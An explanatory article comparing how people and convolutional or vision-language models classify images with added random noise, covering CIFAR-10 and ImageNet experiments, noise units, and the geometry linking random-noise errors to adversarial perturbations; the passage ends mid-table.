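# Noisy images that people read correctly and image classifiers get wrong

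## What does it mean for a person to be right and a classifier wrong about the same noisy image?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture's pixel values and outputs one name from a fixed list of classes. Most of the early experiments on this subject used convolutional classifiers, which slide small learned filters over the picture and use the results to compute a score for each class. The better classifiers match or beat people on clean photographs. But when someone adds random speckle, like the grain in a photo taken in dim light, many classifiers misname pictures that people still read without much trouble.

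A person looking at a small colour photograph of a car with noise added might choose "car", while a classifier outputs "truck", "frog" or "bird". These wrong labels are illustrative, as no published experiment appears to report all three for noisy cars. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) reports the nearest published case, in which a deliberate search for errors produced truck images that a classifier labelled as car with probability 0.99, as bird with up to 0.99 and as frog with 0.88. Confusions between these classes are therefore possible, but this result doesn't show how often random noise would cause them.

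### The photographs and their classes

The car, truck, frog and bird come from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour photographs that researchers have used for years to train and compare classifiers. Each photograph is only 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 numbers. The dataset has 6,000 photographs in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Researchers train classifiers on 50,000 of the photographs and test them on the other 10,000.

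Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* says that "automobile" covers sedans, SUVs and similar vehicles, "truck" covers only big trucks, and pickup trucks belong to neither class. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) lists search keywords for the truck class that give a sense of what counts as big, including dump truck, fire truck, garbage truck and bookmobile. Under these rules, labeling a noisy sedan "truck" is an error, just as labeling it "frog" is, although "truck" looks like a much more forgivable mistake.

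### Adding the noise

Additive noise consists of random values that a program adds to the pixels without regard to what the picture shows. For each value in the picture,

y = clip(x + n)

where x is the clean value, n is the random amount and y is the noisy value. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, the clip step replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. In Gaussian noise, n comes from a bell curve centred on zero, and the standard deviation of that curve, written σ, is the noise level. The program makes a fresh draw for every pixel and, in colour pictures, usually for every colour channel, so one CIFAR-10 photograph takes 3,072 draws. (Some experiments convert the photographs to greyscale before adding noise, as *Anytime Prediction as a Model of Human Reaction Time* (2020) did, and then each pixel needs only one.)

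With σ = 0.05, a draw of +0.03 changes a medium brightness value of 0.50 to 0.53. About 68% of draws leave the value between 0.45 and 0.55, and about 95% leave it between 0.40 and 0.60. Clipping almost never affects values at this brightness, but it can affect very bright ones. A draw of +0.05 would raise a value of 0.98 to 1.03, so the program cuts it back to 1.

Uniform noise has no bell curve, and n is equally likely to fall anywhere between −w and +w. Its standard deviation is w/√3, so a range of about ±0.087 has the same σ of 0.05. The code of Perceptron, a benchmark for testing image models, uses this factor to give its Gaussian and uniform noise the same spread. Comparing experiments requires this conversion because *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), for one, set its uniform noise by the width of the range.

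Many papers count brightness from 0 to 255 instead, the usual range in image files. To convert, multiply by 255: σ = 0.05 becomes 12.75. Engineers also express the amount of noise as a peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, which compares the largest possible pixel value with the mean squared error between the clean and the noisy picture. Ignoring clipping, that error is simply σ², so

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1² / 0.05²) = 10 log₁₀(400) ≈ 26 dB.

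The result is the same on either brightness scale. A higher decibel value means less noise, and doubling σ from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers the value by about 6 decibels, to 20.

Ho-Phuoc (2018), in *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, tested a person and two classifiers on CIFAR-10 photographs with noise of σ = 0.05. The software library YAMLE offers five severities of Gaussian noise for pictures of this size, from σ = 0.04 to σ = 0.10, so 0.05 is near the mild end. For pictures wider than 64 pixels, it goes up to 0.38.

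A paper can mislabel its own noise units. In *Strategies for Robust Image Classification*, Cavey, Dolan and Stock (2020) also added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 and called their noise setting a "variance". They probably meant the standard deviation, because their classifier's accuracy at a setting of 0.05 is close to what Ho-Phuoc measured at σ = 0.05. A true variance of 0.05 would mean σ ≈ 0.22, which is more than four times as large.

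### How a classifier arrives at a label

Cavey and colleagues built a fairly ordinary convolutional classifier for CIFAR-10. Its first layer holds a set of small filters, each a grid of weights. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels covers 27 numbers at a time, nine in each colour channel. At every position in the picture, the network multiplies those numbers by the filter's weights and adds up the products. A filter with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right gives a large sum at a vertical edge where a bright area is to the left of a dark one.

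The network then applies max(0, z) to each sum, a step called rectification, which keeps positive sums and sets negative ones to zero. Later layers filter the responses of earlier layers, so they respond to combinations of edges and patches of colour rather than to raw pixels. Between layers, pooling steps shrink the grid by keeping only the largest response in each small neighbourhood. Finally, the network takes ten weighted sums of the remaining responses. These are the class scores, one each for airplane, automobile and so on.

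The softmax function then turns the ten scores s₁ … s₁₀ into numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₁₀))

People usually read pₖ as the probability that the classifier gives to class k. The model label is the class with the highest pₖ, which is always the class with the highest score.

This procedure has no "none of these" option, so even a picture of pure static gets one of the ten names. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If all ten scores drop by the same amount because the picture doesn't closely resemble any class, the probabilities don't change. If nine scores are equal and the tenth is higher by 1, the leading class gets about 23% and each of the others about 9%, and the classifier still outputs the leading class.

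A designer can give a classifier a way to refuse. Fan and Yezzi (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with an eleventh category for random noise, and reported a small gain in accuracy. But a category for pure noise is of limited help with a noisy picture of a car, where the correct answer is still "automobile". Most comparisons instead take the option of refusing away from people too. In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) asked people to pick one of ten dog breeds for each distorted photograph, with no "don't know" button, because a network always predicts some class. This design, which psychologists call a forced choice, makes the two sets of answers comparable but mixes people's guesses with what they actually saw.

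### Where "correct" comes from

Each noisy picture has three labels. The human label is the class a person chooses for it, the model label is the class the classifier outputs, and the reference label is the class the dataset's makers gave the clean photograph. Experimenters keep the reference label as the correct answer after adding noise, so a score on noisy pictures measures agreement with a judgement somebody made about the clean photograph.

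The photographs in CIFAR-10 come from a larger collection that researchers gathered by typing English nouns into image search engines. Each picture's first label was the search term that found it, and these labels were very unreliable. The makers of CIFAR-10 then removed the pictures with wrong labels. According to *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), they kept a picture only if it contained one dominant object that was easy to identify as a member of its class.

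Most people find the clean photographs easy to label. Ho-Phuoc had six students label each of the 10,000 clean test photographs. All six agreed with the reference label on 7,929 of them, and none did on 29. Other annotators did a good deal worse. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) found that the human labels in CIFAR-N, a public set of annotations for the CIFAR-10 photographs, matched the reference only about 82% of the time. Care and practice may explain much of the difference, since Ho-Phuoc let his students study the classes first, set no time limit and threw out the data of those who had not followed the instructions. Human labels can thus differ from reference labels even without noise, and it takes several observers per picture to tell a mistake from a real ambiguity.

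The person is right and the classifier wrong when the human label for the noisy picture matches the reference label and the model label does not. The error can be attributed to the noise only if the same classifier labelled the clean photograph correctly.

Whether that verdict is interesting depends on what the noise has done to the picture.

Sometimes an object remains easy to recognize despite the noise. Dodge and Karam show dog photographs that at least 90% of their subjects classified correctly but VGG16, a well-known convolutional classifier, got wrong. They also show photographs that VGG16 got right and at least 90% of people got wrong. When nearly everyone identifies the dog correctly, the reference label still fairly describes the noisy picture, and the classifier has missed something that is demonstrably there.

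Heavy noise can instead hide the car so completely that nobody can see it. The reference label is still "automobile", but anyone who picks that class without having seen the clean image is lucky. People and classifiers may still guess differently. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) found that under very strong noise, two networks assigned every picture to the category "bottle", while people continued to spread their answers over all sixteen categories. This difference shows how people and networks respond when they can't identify the object, not that people saw something the networks missed. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2022) constructed pictures that look like plain noise to people but that a model confidently assigns to their original class. The usual scoring counts the model's answers as correct, but that is little reason to trust the model.

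Some changes to the pixels also make people switch to another class. The *Human Perception Robustness Quiz* shows a photograph of a horse before and after a small computed change. People and networks both label the original "horse" and the altered version "dog". Their second answer is wrong according to the reference label, "horse", but that label no longer describes the picture if it now looks like a dog to everyone.

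The puzzle of the noisy car concerns only pictures in which people can still see the car.

### Random noise and computed noise

The change to the horse was an optimised perturbation, also called an adversarial perturbation, which is very different from random noise because somebody computes the change to the pixels in order to alter a model's answer. *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) explains the usual method, which is to calculate how sensitive the classifier's output is to a small change in each pixel, then change all the pixels together in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. In its example, a tiny change makes a network with a thousand classes label a golden retriever a "cabbage butterfly", though the picture looks the same to a person.

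Random noise involves no such calculation. The program that generates it needs no access to the classifier, and nobody picks frog as the target. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness* (2019) describes adversarial distortions as a type of worst-case analysis. Testing with random noise is closer to measuring how a classifier performs under ordinary poor conditions.

The changes also differ in size. Google DeepMind (2024) shows pictures in which changing each pixel value by at most 2 steps out of 255 is enough to make a network output "truck" or "cat". Random noise at σ = 0.05 typically moves each value by around 13 steps. A classifier that fails under random noise therefore fails under a much larger change, but one that nobody designed to fool it. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) calls an image on which errors are likely a hard image,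 and notes that this alone does not make it an adversarial example. The noisy car is a hard image for the classifier in this sense.

### Two functions of the same pixels

A person can see a car where a competent classifier sees a frog because the two answers come from different functions. Each function takes the same 3,072 numbers and returns one of ten names. Treating a person as a function is a simplification, since the same person may answer differently on another day or after seeing a different series of pictures. During training, the classifier's weights were adjusted until its labels agreed with the reference labels on the training photographs. If those photographs were clean, the weights were never adjusted to produce agreement on noisy ones.

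A simple example shows how two such functions can disagree. Suppose a patch of 8 by 8 pixels is 0.06 brighter than the patch to its right, and we use two rules to decide which patch is brighter. One rule compares the average values of the 64 pixels in each patch. The other compares just two neighbouring pixels, one on each side of the border. On the clean image, both rules always give the correct answer.

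Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 to the picture affects the two rules very differently. Averaging over 64 pixels largely cancels the noise, so the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of only 0.05 × √(2/64) ≈ 0.009. The true difference of 0.06 is nearly seven times that, so the first rule almost never fails. The second rule compares two single pixels, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.07. That is more than the difference the rule is supposed to detect, so it picks the wrong side about one time in five. People and trained networks are far more complicated than either rule, and finding out which quantities they rely on takes experiments.

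## How large is the gap between people and classifiers on noisy images?

Experiments published in 2017 and 2018 measured how much people outperform classifiers on noisy photographs. They used different pictures and amounts of noise, and their participants worked under very different conditions. The size of the gap depends on all of these.

### One person and two networks on CIFAR-10

Ho-Phuoc ran the experiment closest to the noisy car example. Sixty students each labelled 1,000 of the clean CIFAR-10 test photographs, and on average they chose the reference label 93.91% of the time. He also ran five convolutional classifiers on all 10,000 photographs. LeNet, an early design for reading handwritten characters, scored 80.86%, and another older design scored 89.28%. The other three were residual networks, which add the input of each block of layers to its output, and all three scored above the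 students' average. The best, a "wide" residual network with more filters per layer, scored 96.96%.

Even without noise, the wide network mislabelled 1.36% (about 108) of the 7,929 photographs that all six students had labelled correctly. Ho-Phuoc concludes that networks are less reliable than people on easy images. But the comparison favours the students, because he chose pictures they had all got right, which guarantees them a score of 100%. A seventh student would probably have missed a few. Choosing pictures by the students' answers also affects his finding that even LeNet beat the students on pictures that at least three of the six had got wrong.

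He then added Gaussian noise to the images and tested the two best networks again. Both had been trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with random patches cut out, a common way to raise accuracy. Neither had been trained on noisy images. The table gives noise levels on the 0-to-1 brightness scale.

| | Clean | σ = 0.03 | σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network | 96.96% | 84.40% | 60.90% |
| Narrower residual network | 96.18% | 77.35% | 52.06% |
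| People | 93.91% (60 students) | not tested | 90.10% (one person) |

Noise at σ = 0.03 typically shifts a pixel value by fewer than 8 steps out of 255, yet it lowers the wide network's accuracy by over 12 percentage points. At σ = 0.05, that network mislabels 39.1% of the photographs, about thirteen times as many as without noise. Accuracy on clean photographs is also a poor guide to accuracy under noise. The two networks differ by less than one percentage point on clean photographs but by almost nine at σ = 0.05.

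The evidence on human accuracy is thin. The 90.10% comes from one person, who had not taken part in the main experiment and who labelled 1,000 noisy photographs. Ho-Phuoc calls it a rough estimate. Using a sample of 1,000 photographs gives an uncertainty of about two points either way, which is small next to the 29-point gap. But one person's score doesn't show how much people vary in how well they read noisy images. Ho-Phuoc also did not report this person's score on clean photographs. If it was near the students' average, noise lowered the person's accuracy by about four points and the wide network's by 36.

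Some of the test conditions helped the people. The students had no time limit, so they could take breaks and spread the work over several days. The person in the noise test also saw the same noise level in every picture, which gives the eye a chance to adjust.

The photographs were only 32 by 32 pixels, which put people at a disadvantage. The students confused deer with horses and cats with dogs even in clean pictures, and Ho-Phuoc expects they would have done better with larger ones. The networks also had more practice, since they went through the whole training set, while the students tended to stop studying it early because most of the pictures seemed easy.

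### How often the person is right and the network wrong

Two accuracy scores don't show how often a person and a network disagree about the same picture, but they do set limits. Suppose that 90.1% and 60.9% held for the same 1,000 noisy photographs, so that the person is right on 901 and the wide network on 609. Even if the person is right on every one of the network's 609, there are 292 others on which the person is right and the network wrong. The number also can't be higher than 391, because the network makes only 391 errors. Therefore

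29.2% ≤ share with the person right and the network wrong ≤ 39.1%.

The upper limit applies if all of the person's 99 errors fall on pictures that the network gets right. If the two sets of errors were independent, the share would be 0.901 × 0.391, or about 35%. The true value depends on whether people and networks tend to fail on the same pictures.

The lower limit also means that the person correctly reads at least 292 of the 391 images the network gets wrong, or about three quarters of them. So in most of these images, a person can still recognize the object despite the noise.

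The wide network mislabels 3.04% of the clean photographs, so a few of its errors on the noisy ones would have happened anyway. Subtracting that 3.04% from the lower limit still leaves 26%. So on at least a quarter of the noisy photographs, the person would be right and the network would be wrong about a picture it had labelled correctly before the noise was added. On clean photographs, a person can be right and the network wrong at most 3.04% of the time.

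These figures depend on the network scoring about the same on the 1,000 photographs the person labeled as it did on all 10,000. If those photographs were chosen at random, the two scores should be within about three points of each other. Under this kind of noise, it would be common for a person to label an image correctly and the network to get it wrong.

### Dog breeds in heavier noise

Dodge and Karam used larger photographs and much more noise. They took their photographs from ImageNet, a database of millions of labelled images. They chose ten breeds of dog so that the classes would be hard to tell apart. They recruited 15 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person looked through 25 clean examples of every breed and then labelled 50 new clean photographs, with an average accuracy of 92.9%. One person scored 8%, about what guessing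 would give, and Dodge and Karam excluded that person's data.

The main test had 200 photographs, half with Gaussian noise and half with blur, at five strengths each. The noise ran from σ = 40 to σ = 200 on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 0.16 to 0.78 on the 0-to-1 scale. Dodge and Karam went this high because people in a preliminary test still did well at σ = 100 (about 0.39).

People and networks were about equally accurate on clean photographs. With noise or blur, people were clearly more accurate than all three networks tested (VGG16, Google's Inception version 3 and a 50-layer residual network). Noise reduced the networks' accuracy faster than blur did, while the opposite was true for people, so the gap between them was larger with noise.

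People can cope with σ = 0.39 here, even though σ = 0.05 already looks rough on a CIFAR-10 photograph, because these pictures have many more pixels. A dog 200 pixels wide covers a hundred times as many pixels as a dog 20 pixels wide, so averaging the brightness of one of its ears leaves only a tenth as much noise. The same σ therefore disturbs a large picture much less than a small one, and comparing noise levels between experiments makes sense only if the pictures are of similar size.

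Both the networks and the people had some help with the task. All three networks had already been trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which include these ten breeds, before Dodge and Karam gave them a new final layer for the ten-way choice. This was far more training in telling breeds apart than most people get. The people could look at example photographs of any breed while deciding. They also took their time, spending a median of six seconds on each clean photograph in the preliminary round.

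The scoring can favor people over the classifiers. Dodge and Karam first showed each photograph at its highest noise level. If the person named the breed correctly, they assumed the person would also have recognized it at every lower level and did not show it again. If not, the photograph came back later with less noise. This order kept people from using their memory of a cleaner version to recognize a noisy one, but it also means that one lucky guess counts as a correct answer at all the lower levels.

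Someone who guessed at random each time would get credit for 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, of the photographs at the lowest of the five noise levels. Dodge and Karam applied the same rule to the networks so that people would have no advantage. But the extra chances help a person who changes their guess more than a network that gives the same wrong answer at every level. The rule therefore probably overstates people's accuracy somewhat at the lower noise levels. It can't at the highest level, because each photograph had appeared only once by then.

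### Sixteen categories in a fifth of a second

A group at the University of Tübingen gave people much less time. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* reports twelve experiments, each on a different way of degrading photographs, with 82,880 human trials in total. In the noise experiment, which had appeared a year earlier in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, five people each judged 1,280 pictures, for 6,400 of the trials.

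The participants sat in a dark room with their chins on a rest. A small square showed them where to look for 300 milliseconds, then the photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds. A patterned image called a mask immediately replaced it for another 200 milliseconds. The participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of sixteen icons, which included a car, a truck and a bird. Missing the deadline counted as a wrong answer, but this happened in only 1% to 2% of trials.

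The short viewing time and the mask are used because later stages of vision in the brain can influence earlier ones, while signals in the networks only go forward. The mask is supposed to cut off most of the brain's feedback and so make people and networks more alike. This clearly favours the networks, since it restricts only how people process the images.

For the noise test, the researchers turned the photographs into greyscale and reduced their contrast to 30%, which left room to add noise without much clipping. They then added uniform noise between −w and +w, at eight widths w from 0 to 0.9 on the 0-to-1 scale. A width of 0.10 corresponds to σ ≈ 0.058, close to Ho-Phuoc's noise level. But because the contrast is only 30% of the original, this noise is as strong relative to the image as σ ≈ 0.19 would be at full contrast.

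The 2017 results for people and three pretrained networks, meaning networks used as they came from their training on ImageNet, were as follows.

| | People | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without noise | 80.5% | 89.9% | 81.7% | 70.0% |
| Accuracy at w = 0.10 | 75.1% | 44.0% | 34.0% | 19.3% |
| Width at which accuracy is about 46% | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Width at which accuracy is about 17% | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

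VGG-16 was nine points more accurate than people without the noise and 31 points less accurate with it. The noise lowered people's accuracy by five points and each network's by between 46 and 51. AlexNet ended up not far above the 6.25% expected from guessing. Each human percentage comes from 800 trials, 160 per participant, so it is accurate to within about three points if the participants were fairly typical. This is much stronger evidence than a single person's score. Applying the CIFAR-10 calculation here gives a similar result, with people right and VGG-16 wrong on at least 31% of the pictures at w = 0.10.

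The lower half of the table shows the gap in terms of noise instead of accuracy. People could tolerate a range of noise three to six times as wide as the networks could before their accuracy fell to the same level. These ratios are approximate because the researchers matched the accuracies to within five points. This is arguably the better measure, because the gap in accuracy depends so much on the noise level. A gap of 31 points, for example, applies to one noise level in one experiment. Without noise, people were more accurate than AlexNet but not the other networks. In extremely heavy noise, the gap has to close because neither people nor networks can recognize anything.

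In the 2018 paper, the researchers ran the test with VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. People were again well ahead on noisy pictures. They also had a large lead on blurred and rotated pictures, but only a small one on low-contrast pictures, and they did about as well as the networks when the researchers changed or removed the colours.

### Who had the easier test in Tübingen?

The networks choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which are too many for people to keep in mind, so the researchers assigned the classes to the sixteen categories and ignored those that fitted none. For each picture, they added up the network's probabilities for the classes in each category and counted the category with the largest sum as the network's answer.

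This rule mostly helps the networks. Mistaking one breed of dog for another doesn't count as an error, and a network whose most probable class is outside the sixteen categories can still be scored as correct. But the rule has a side effect when a network gives no class a high probability. More than a hundred of the 1,000 classes are breeds of dog, so if a network spread its probability evenly over all of them, the sum for "dog" would be very large even though no single breed stood out.

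The choice of photographs also helped the networks. The researchers took them from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had already trained on clean versions of the test images. Ho-Phuoc's study and Dodge and Karam's study both used photographs that their networks had not trained on. Familiarity with the images probably raised the networks' scores on clean images and so made their fall under noise look steeper. It can't explain why the networks ended up scoring lower than people.

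People also saw the noise levels in random order. The 2017 paper suggests that this may have lowered their scores, because people tend to do better when the same level comes up many times in a row. They practiced for about ten minutes before the experiment, mostly to learn the task and where the icons were.

The display, on the other hand, may have favoured people. Each photograph was 256 pixels wide and took up three degrees of the participant's field of view, or about 85 pixels per degree. Normal eyesight can separate roughly 60 pixels per degree, so the eye would have blended some neighbouring pixels and averaged away part of the noise, whereas a network receives each pixel value separately. Nobody measured how much this helped in these experiments, but it would be easy to test by seating people closer to the screen.

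Overall, the conditions in Tübingen put the people at a disadvantage, but they still did far better than the networks. This result is therefore stronger than Ho-Phuoc's, in which the person had as much time as they wanted.

### People had seen noise before

Another objection is that adults have spent years looking at things in poor light, through rain and on bad screens, while the pretrained networks had learned mostly from clear photographs. Dodge and Karam acknowledge that their subjects had seen noisy and blurred pictures before, and that this makes it hard to separate ability from experience.

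The Tübingen group replied by testing a distortion that people were unlikely to have seen before. They used a program called the eidolon factory, which displaces parts of a picture so that outlines wobble and break up. At one intermediate strength, people recognized 75.3% of the pictures, while the three networks averaged 38.3%. The group argued in its 2017 paper that people's robustness must therefore go beyond the distortions they have experienced.

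This reply is weaker than it first appears. According to the same paper, the inventors of eidolons designed them to resemble the way objects look in peripheral vision. Everyone has a lifetime's experience of that, so people who have never seen an eidolon on a screen may still have had practice with something similar. The 2018 paper gives the more familiar example that people can recognize objects through a shower of confetti the first time they see one. That seems right, although it is an everyday observation and not a measurement.

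The objection matters more for explaining the gap than for measuring it. When we compare how accurately people and classifiers read noisy photographs, experience is part of what people bring to the task. But a fair test of whether a convolutional network is a worse design for seeing through noise requires giving the network some experience of noise too, which experimenters have done separately.

### Newer models

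All the networks in these experiments are now old. Robert Geirhos, the first author of both Tübingen papers, and his colleagues compared people with newer models in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). They collected new data from 90 participants and tested models trained on as many as a billion images, compared with a little over a million for the standard ImageNet networks. The best models were more accurate than people on most of the tests with distorted or otherwise unusual pictures, so people's large lead in the comparison was not permanent. The participants again saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, so the results don't show that the models would beat someone who could look for longer.

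Many current systems are vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and answer in words. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested eleven of these models on degraded pictures. All eleven are publicly downloadable and have 4 to 30 billion parameters, so the results don't cover the largest commercial systems. In the main comparison, nine of the models answered 869 multiple-choice questions from a test called MMBench and got 85% to 91% right on clean pictures.

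The benchmark includes Gaussian noise at σ = 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale. At σ = 0.02, average accuracy rose by a fraction of a point, which Saxena and colleagues think may be chance. Even at σ = 0.10, Gaussian noise was not among the five most harmful changes for any of the nine models. For the largest model, Qwen3-VL-30B, the fifth most harmful change lowered accuracy by 5.7 points, so the noise can't have lowered it by more than that.

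Ho-Phuoc's wide network lost 36 points at half that noise level. The large difference between the two results isn't a direct measure of progress, because his photographs were tiny and naming one of ten objects is a different task from answering a multiple-choice question about a scene.

Shot noise did more damage. It imitates a camera sensor that catches too little light, and unlike additive noise it depends on the picture, since brighter areas fluctuate more. At the strongest setting, average losses by model family were:

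| Model family | Loss in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 5.1 |
| Molmo2 | 5.6 |
| InternVL3.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 3 (one model) | 12.9 |

The strongest shot noise is probably much heavier than the strongest Gaussian noise in the benchmark. With the usual formula, its standard deviation would be about 0.32 at medium brightness. But it hurt the models much less than some changes that add no random values. Turning the pictures upside down lowered the nine models' scores by an average of 10.3 points, and the most severe enlargement lowered each model's score by at least 26.

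These losses slightly understate how much noise affects the models' use of the pictures, because some MMBench questions can be answered without them. When Saxena and colleagues removed the pictures, the models still answered a little over 40% of the questions correctly, and noise can't lower that baseline. Having the picture raised Gemma 3's score by 44 points, and the strongest shot noise removed about 29% of that gain. For the Qwen3-VL models, it removed about 11%.

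Saxena and colleagues measured how much accuracy these models lose when the pictures get noisy, but they collected no human answers. To compare the models with people, participants would need to answer the same questions about the same noisy pictures.

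## Why can random noise change a classifier's answer?

A classifier outputs the class with the highest score, so noise changes the answer only when it makes another class's score the highest. How often this happens depends on how much the noise changes the scores and on the size of the top class's original lead. For a very simple classifier, we can calculate the probability exactly.

### One flat boundary

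Take a classifier with only two classes, automobile and truck, that computes each score as a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values. The lead of automobile over truck, known as the decision margin, is then a weighted sum too:

m = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂ + b

Each w is the difference between the two classes' weights for one pixel value, and b is a constant. The classifier's answer is "automobile" when m is positive and "truck" when it is negative.

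A photograph can also be treated as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, one for each value. The points where m = 0 form a flat surface in this space, the decision boundary. The distance from a photograph to the boundary is

d = m / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₀₇₂²).

Changing one pixel value by 0.1 moves the photograph a distance of 0.1, and so does changing a hundred values by 0.01 each.

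Gaussian noise adds a random amount to m. This amount is a weighted sum of 3,072 independent draws, so it follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ‖w‖. Ignoring clipping, the probability that it carries a photograph of a car across the boundary is

P(error) = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For a photograph at d = 0.1, noise with σ = 0.05 puts the boundary two standard deviations away, and 2.3% of noisy copies end up on the wrong side. At σ = 0.10 the boundary is only one standard deviation away and 15.9% do. Doubling the noise makes errors seven times as common.

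Ho-Phuoc's wide residual network made more errors than a single flat boundary near each photograph can explain. It mislabelled 15.6% of the CIFAR-10 photographs at σ = 0.03 and 39.1% at σ = 0.05. Given the first figure, the formula for a single flat boundary allows at most about 27% errors at σ = 0.05, however the distances vary between photographs. But a network with ten classes can have up to nine boundaries around each photograph, and the noise needs to cross only one of them. With nine flat boundaries at equal distances in unrelated directions, the same calculation gives about 63%, so a few nearby flat boundaries could produce the measured 39.1%.

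### Most of the noise points the wrong way

Noise with σ = 0.05 typically moves a CIFAR-10 photograph a distance of 0.05 × √3072, or about 2.8. That is 28 times the distance to a boundary at d = 0.1, yet the noise moves the photograph across that boundary only 2.3% of the time. The noise is spread evenly over 3,072 perpendicular directions, so it typically moves the photograph by only 0.05 along any one of them, including the direction that leads straight to the boundary.

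An optimised perturbation points entirely in the direction that changes the classifier's answer, so a length barely above 0.1 is enough. Spread evenly over all the pixel values, that would alter each by about 0.0018, which is less than half of one brightness step out of 255. A classifier can therefore usually withstand visible random noise and still fail under a computed change too small for anyone to see.

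Real networks don't have perfectly flat boundaries, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that much the same relationship holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. The distance to a label change in a random direction is roughly √n times the distance to the nearest boundary, where n is the number of pixel values (√n is about 55 for CIFAR-10). The factor is approximate because some random directions can point more directly towards the boundary than others.

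To test the theory, Fawzi and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would alter a network's label, using only combinations of a limited number of random patterns. With one pattern for every hundred pixel values, the theory predicts a change √100 = 10 times as long as the smallest unrestricted one. The average over 1,000 photographs was 11 times for LeNet on CIFAR-10 and 10.4 times for VGG-19 on ImageNet. These results suggest that the boundaries near real photographs are close to flat. But the search could still combine about 31 patterns on CIFAR-10, so it did not test purely random noise. Their single example of that is a photograph of a cauliflower, which a network relabelled "artichoke" under random noise, a partly random change and a fully optimised one. The random noise had to be strong enough to see clearly.

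The same reasoning covers uniform noise. A weighted sum of thousands of small independent values approximately follows a bell curve, however each value is distributed, unless a few pixels dominate the sum. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) used the distance to the boundary to derive limits on robustness to several kinds of random noise, and found that these limits accurately predicted the robustness of deep networks.

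### Using random errors to predict optimised ones

The formula also works backwards. If we know how often noise causes errors, we can calculate how far away the boundary must be:

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(error rate)

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, describe a linear classifier that gets 1% of noisy copies of an image wrong at σ = 0.1. Its decision boundary must be about 0.23 from the original image. On CIFAR-10, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the original, more than twenty times as far. Even a 1% error rate therefore implies that a very small optimised perturbation can cause an error.

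Researchers checked whether real networks follow this rule. For each test photograph, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were errors, then searched for the closest error of any kind. For most photographs in both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the closest error they found was near the distance that the linear formula predicts. The largest departures came from a network trained on optimised perturbations, whose errors were farther away than predicted. The search can miss the closest error, so the true distances may be somewhat shorter than the measured ones.

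One of their diagrams shows a slice through the space around a CIFAR-10 photograph, with noise of σ = 0.04 pushing some copies into a region labelled "frog". An error that they found by adding random noise and one that they found by searching lie in the same region, behind a nearly straight edge. The search reached "frog" at a distance of 0.159, about twice the predicted 0.081. (The caption gives the share of copies labelled frog as 0.21%, but the formula turns that into a distance of about 0.115. A share of 2.1% would give 0.081, so the caption may have a misplaced decimal point.)

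Ford and colleagues also use a theorem about Gaussian noise that holds for a boundary of any shape. If a fraction μ of the noisy copies of a photograph are errors, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With 10% errors at σ = 0.05, that distance is 0.064. No boundary with the same error rate keeps the typical noisy copy farther from an error than a flat one does. The networks they tested were already near this limit, so a designer would have to make errors under random noise rarer to keep noisy pictures farther from errors.

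So the two kinds of failure are closely related, and a photograph near a boundary is exposed to both.

### Rectification turns noise into a shift

In a linear classifier, the average score over many noisy copies of an image equals the clean image's score. If the classifier labels the clean image correctly and only one decision boundary is nearby, noise can make it wrong at most half the time. Convolutional networks don't have this guarantee because they rectify their filters' responses.

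Consider a filter of 3 by 3 pixels that detects vertical edges, with weights of +1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and −1 on the right, in all three colour channels. On a smooth patch of car door, the positive and negative products cancel and the sum is zero. Noise with σ = 0.05 makes the sum fluctuate with a standard deviation of s = 0.05 × √18 ≈ 0.21, as often below zero as above it. Rectification removes the negative sums, so the average response is no longer zero. For a bell curve centred on zero, it is

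s / √(2π) ≈ 0.4s

or about 0.085 here. A real edge where the brightness drops by 0.06 would give this filter a sum of 0.54. The noise therefore produces an average of about 16% of that response at every position on the smooth door.

The size of the shift depends on what the filter's sum was before the noise.

| Sum on the clean photograph | Response without noise | Average response with noise |
|---|---|---|
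| −2s | 0 | 0.01s |
| −s | 0 | 0.08s |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40s |
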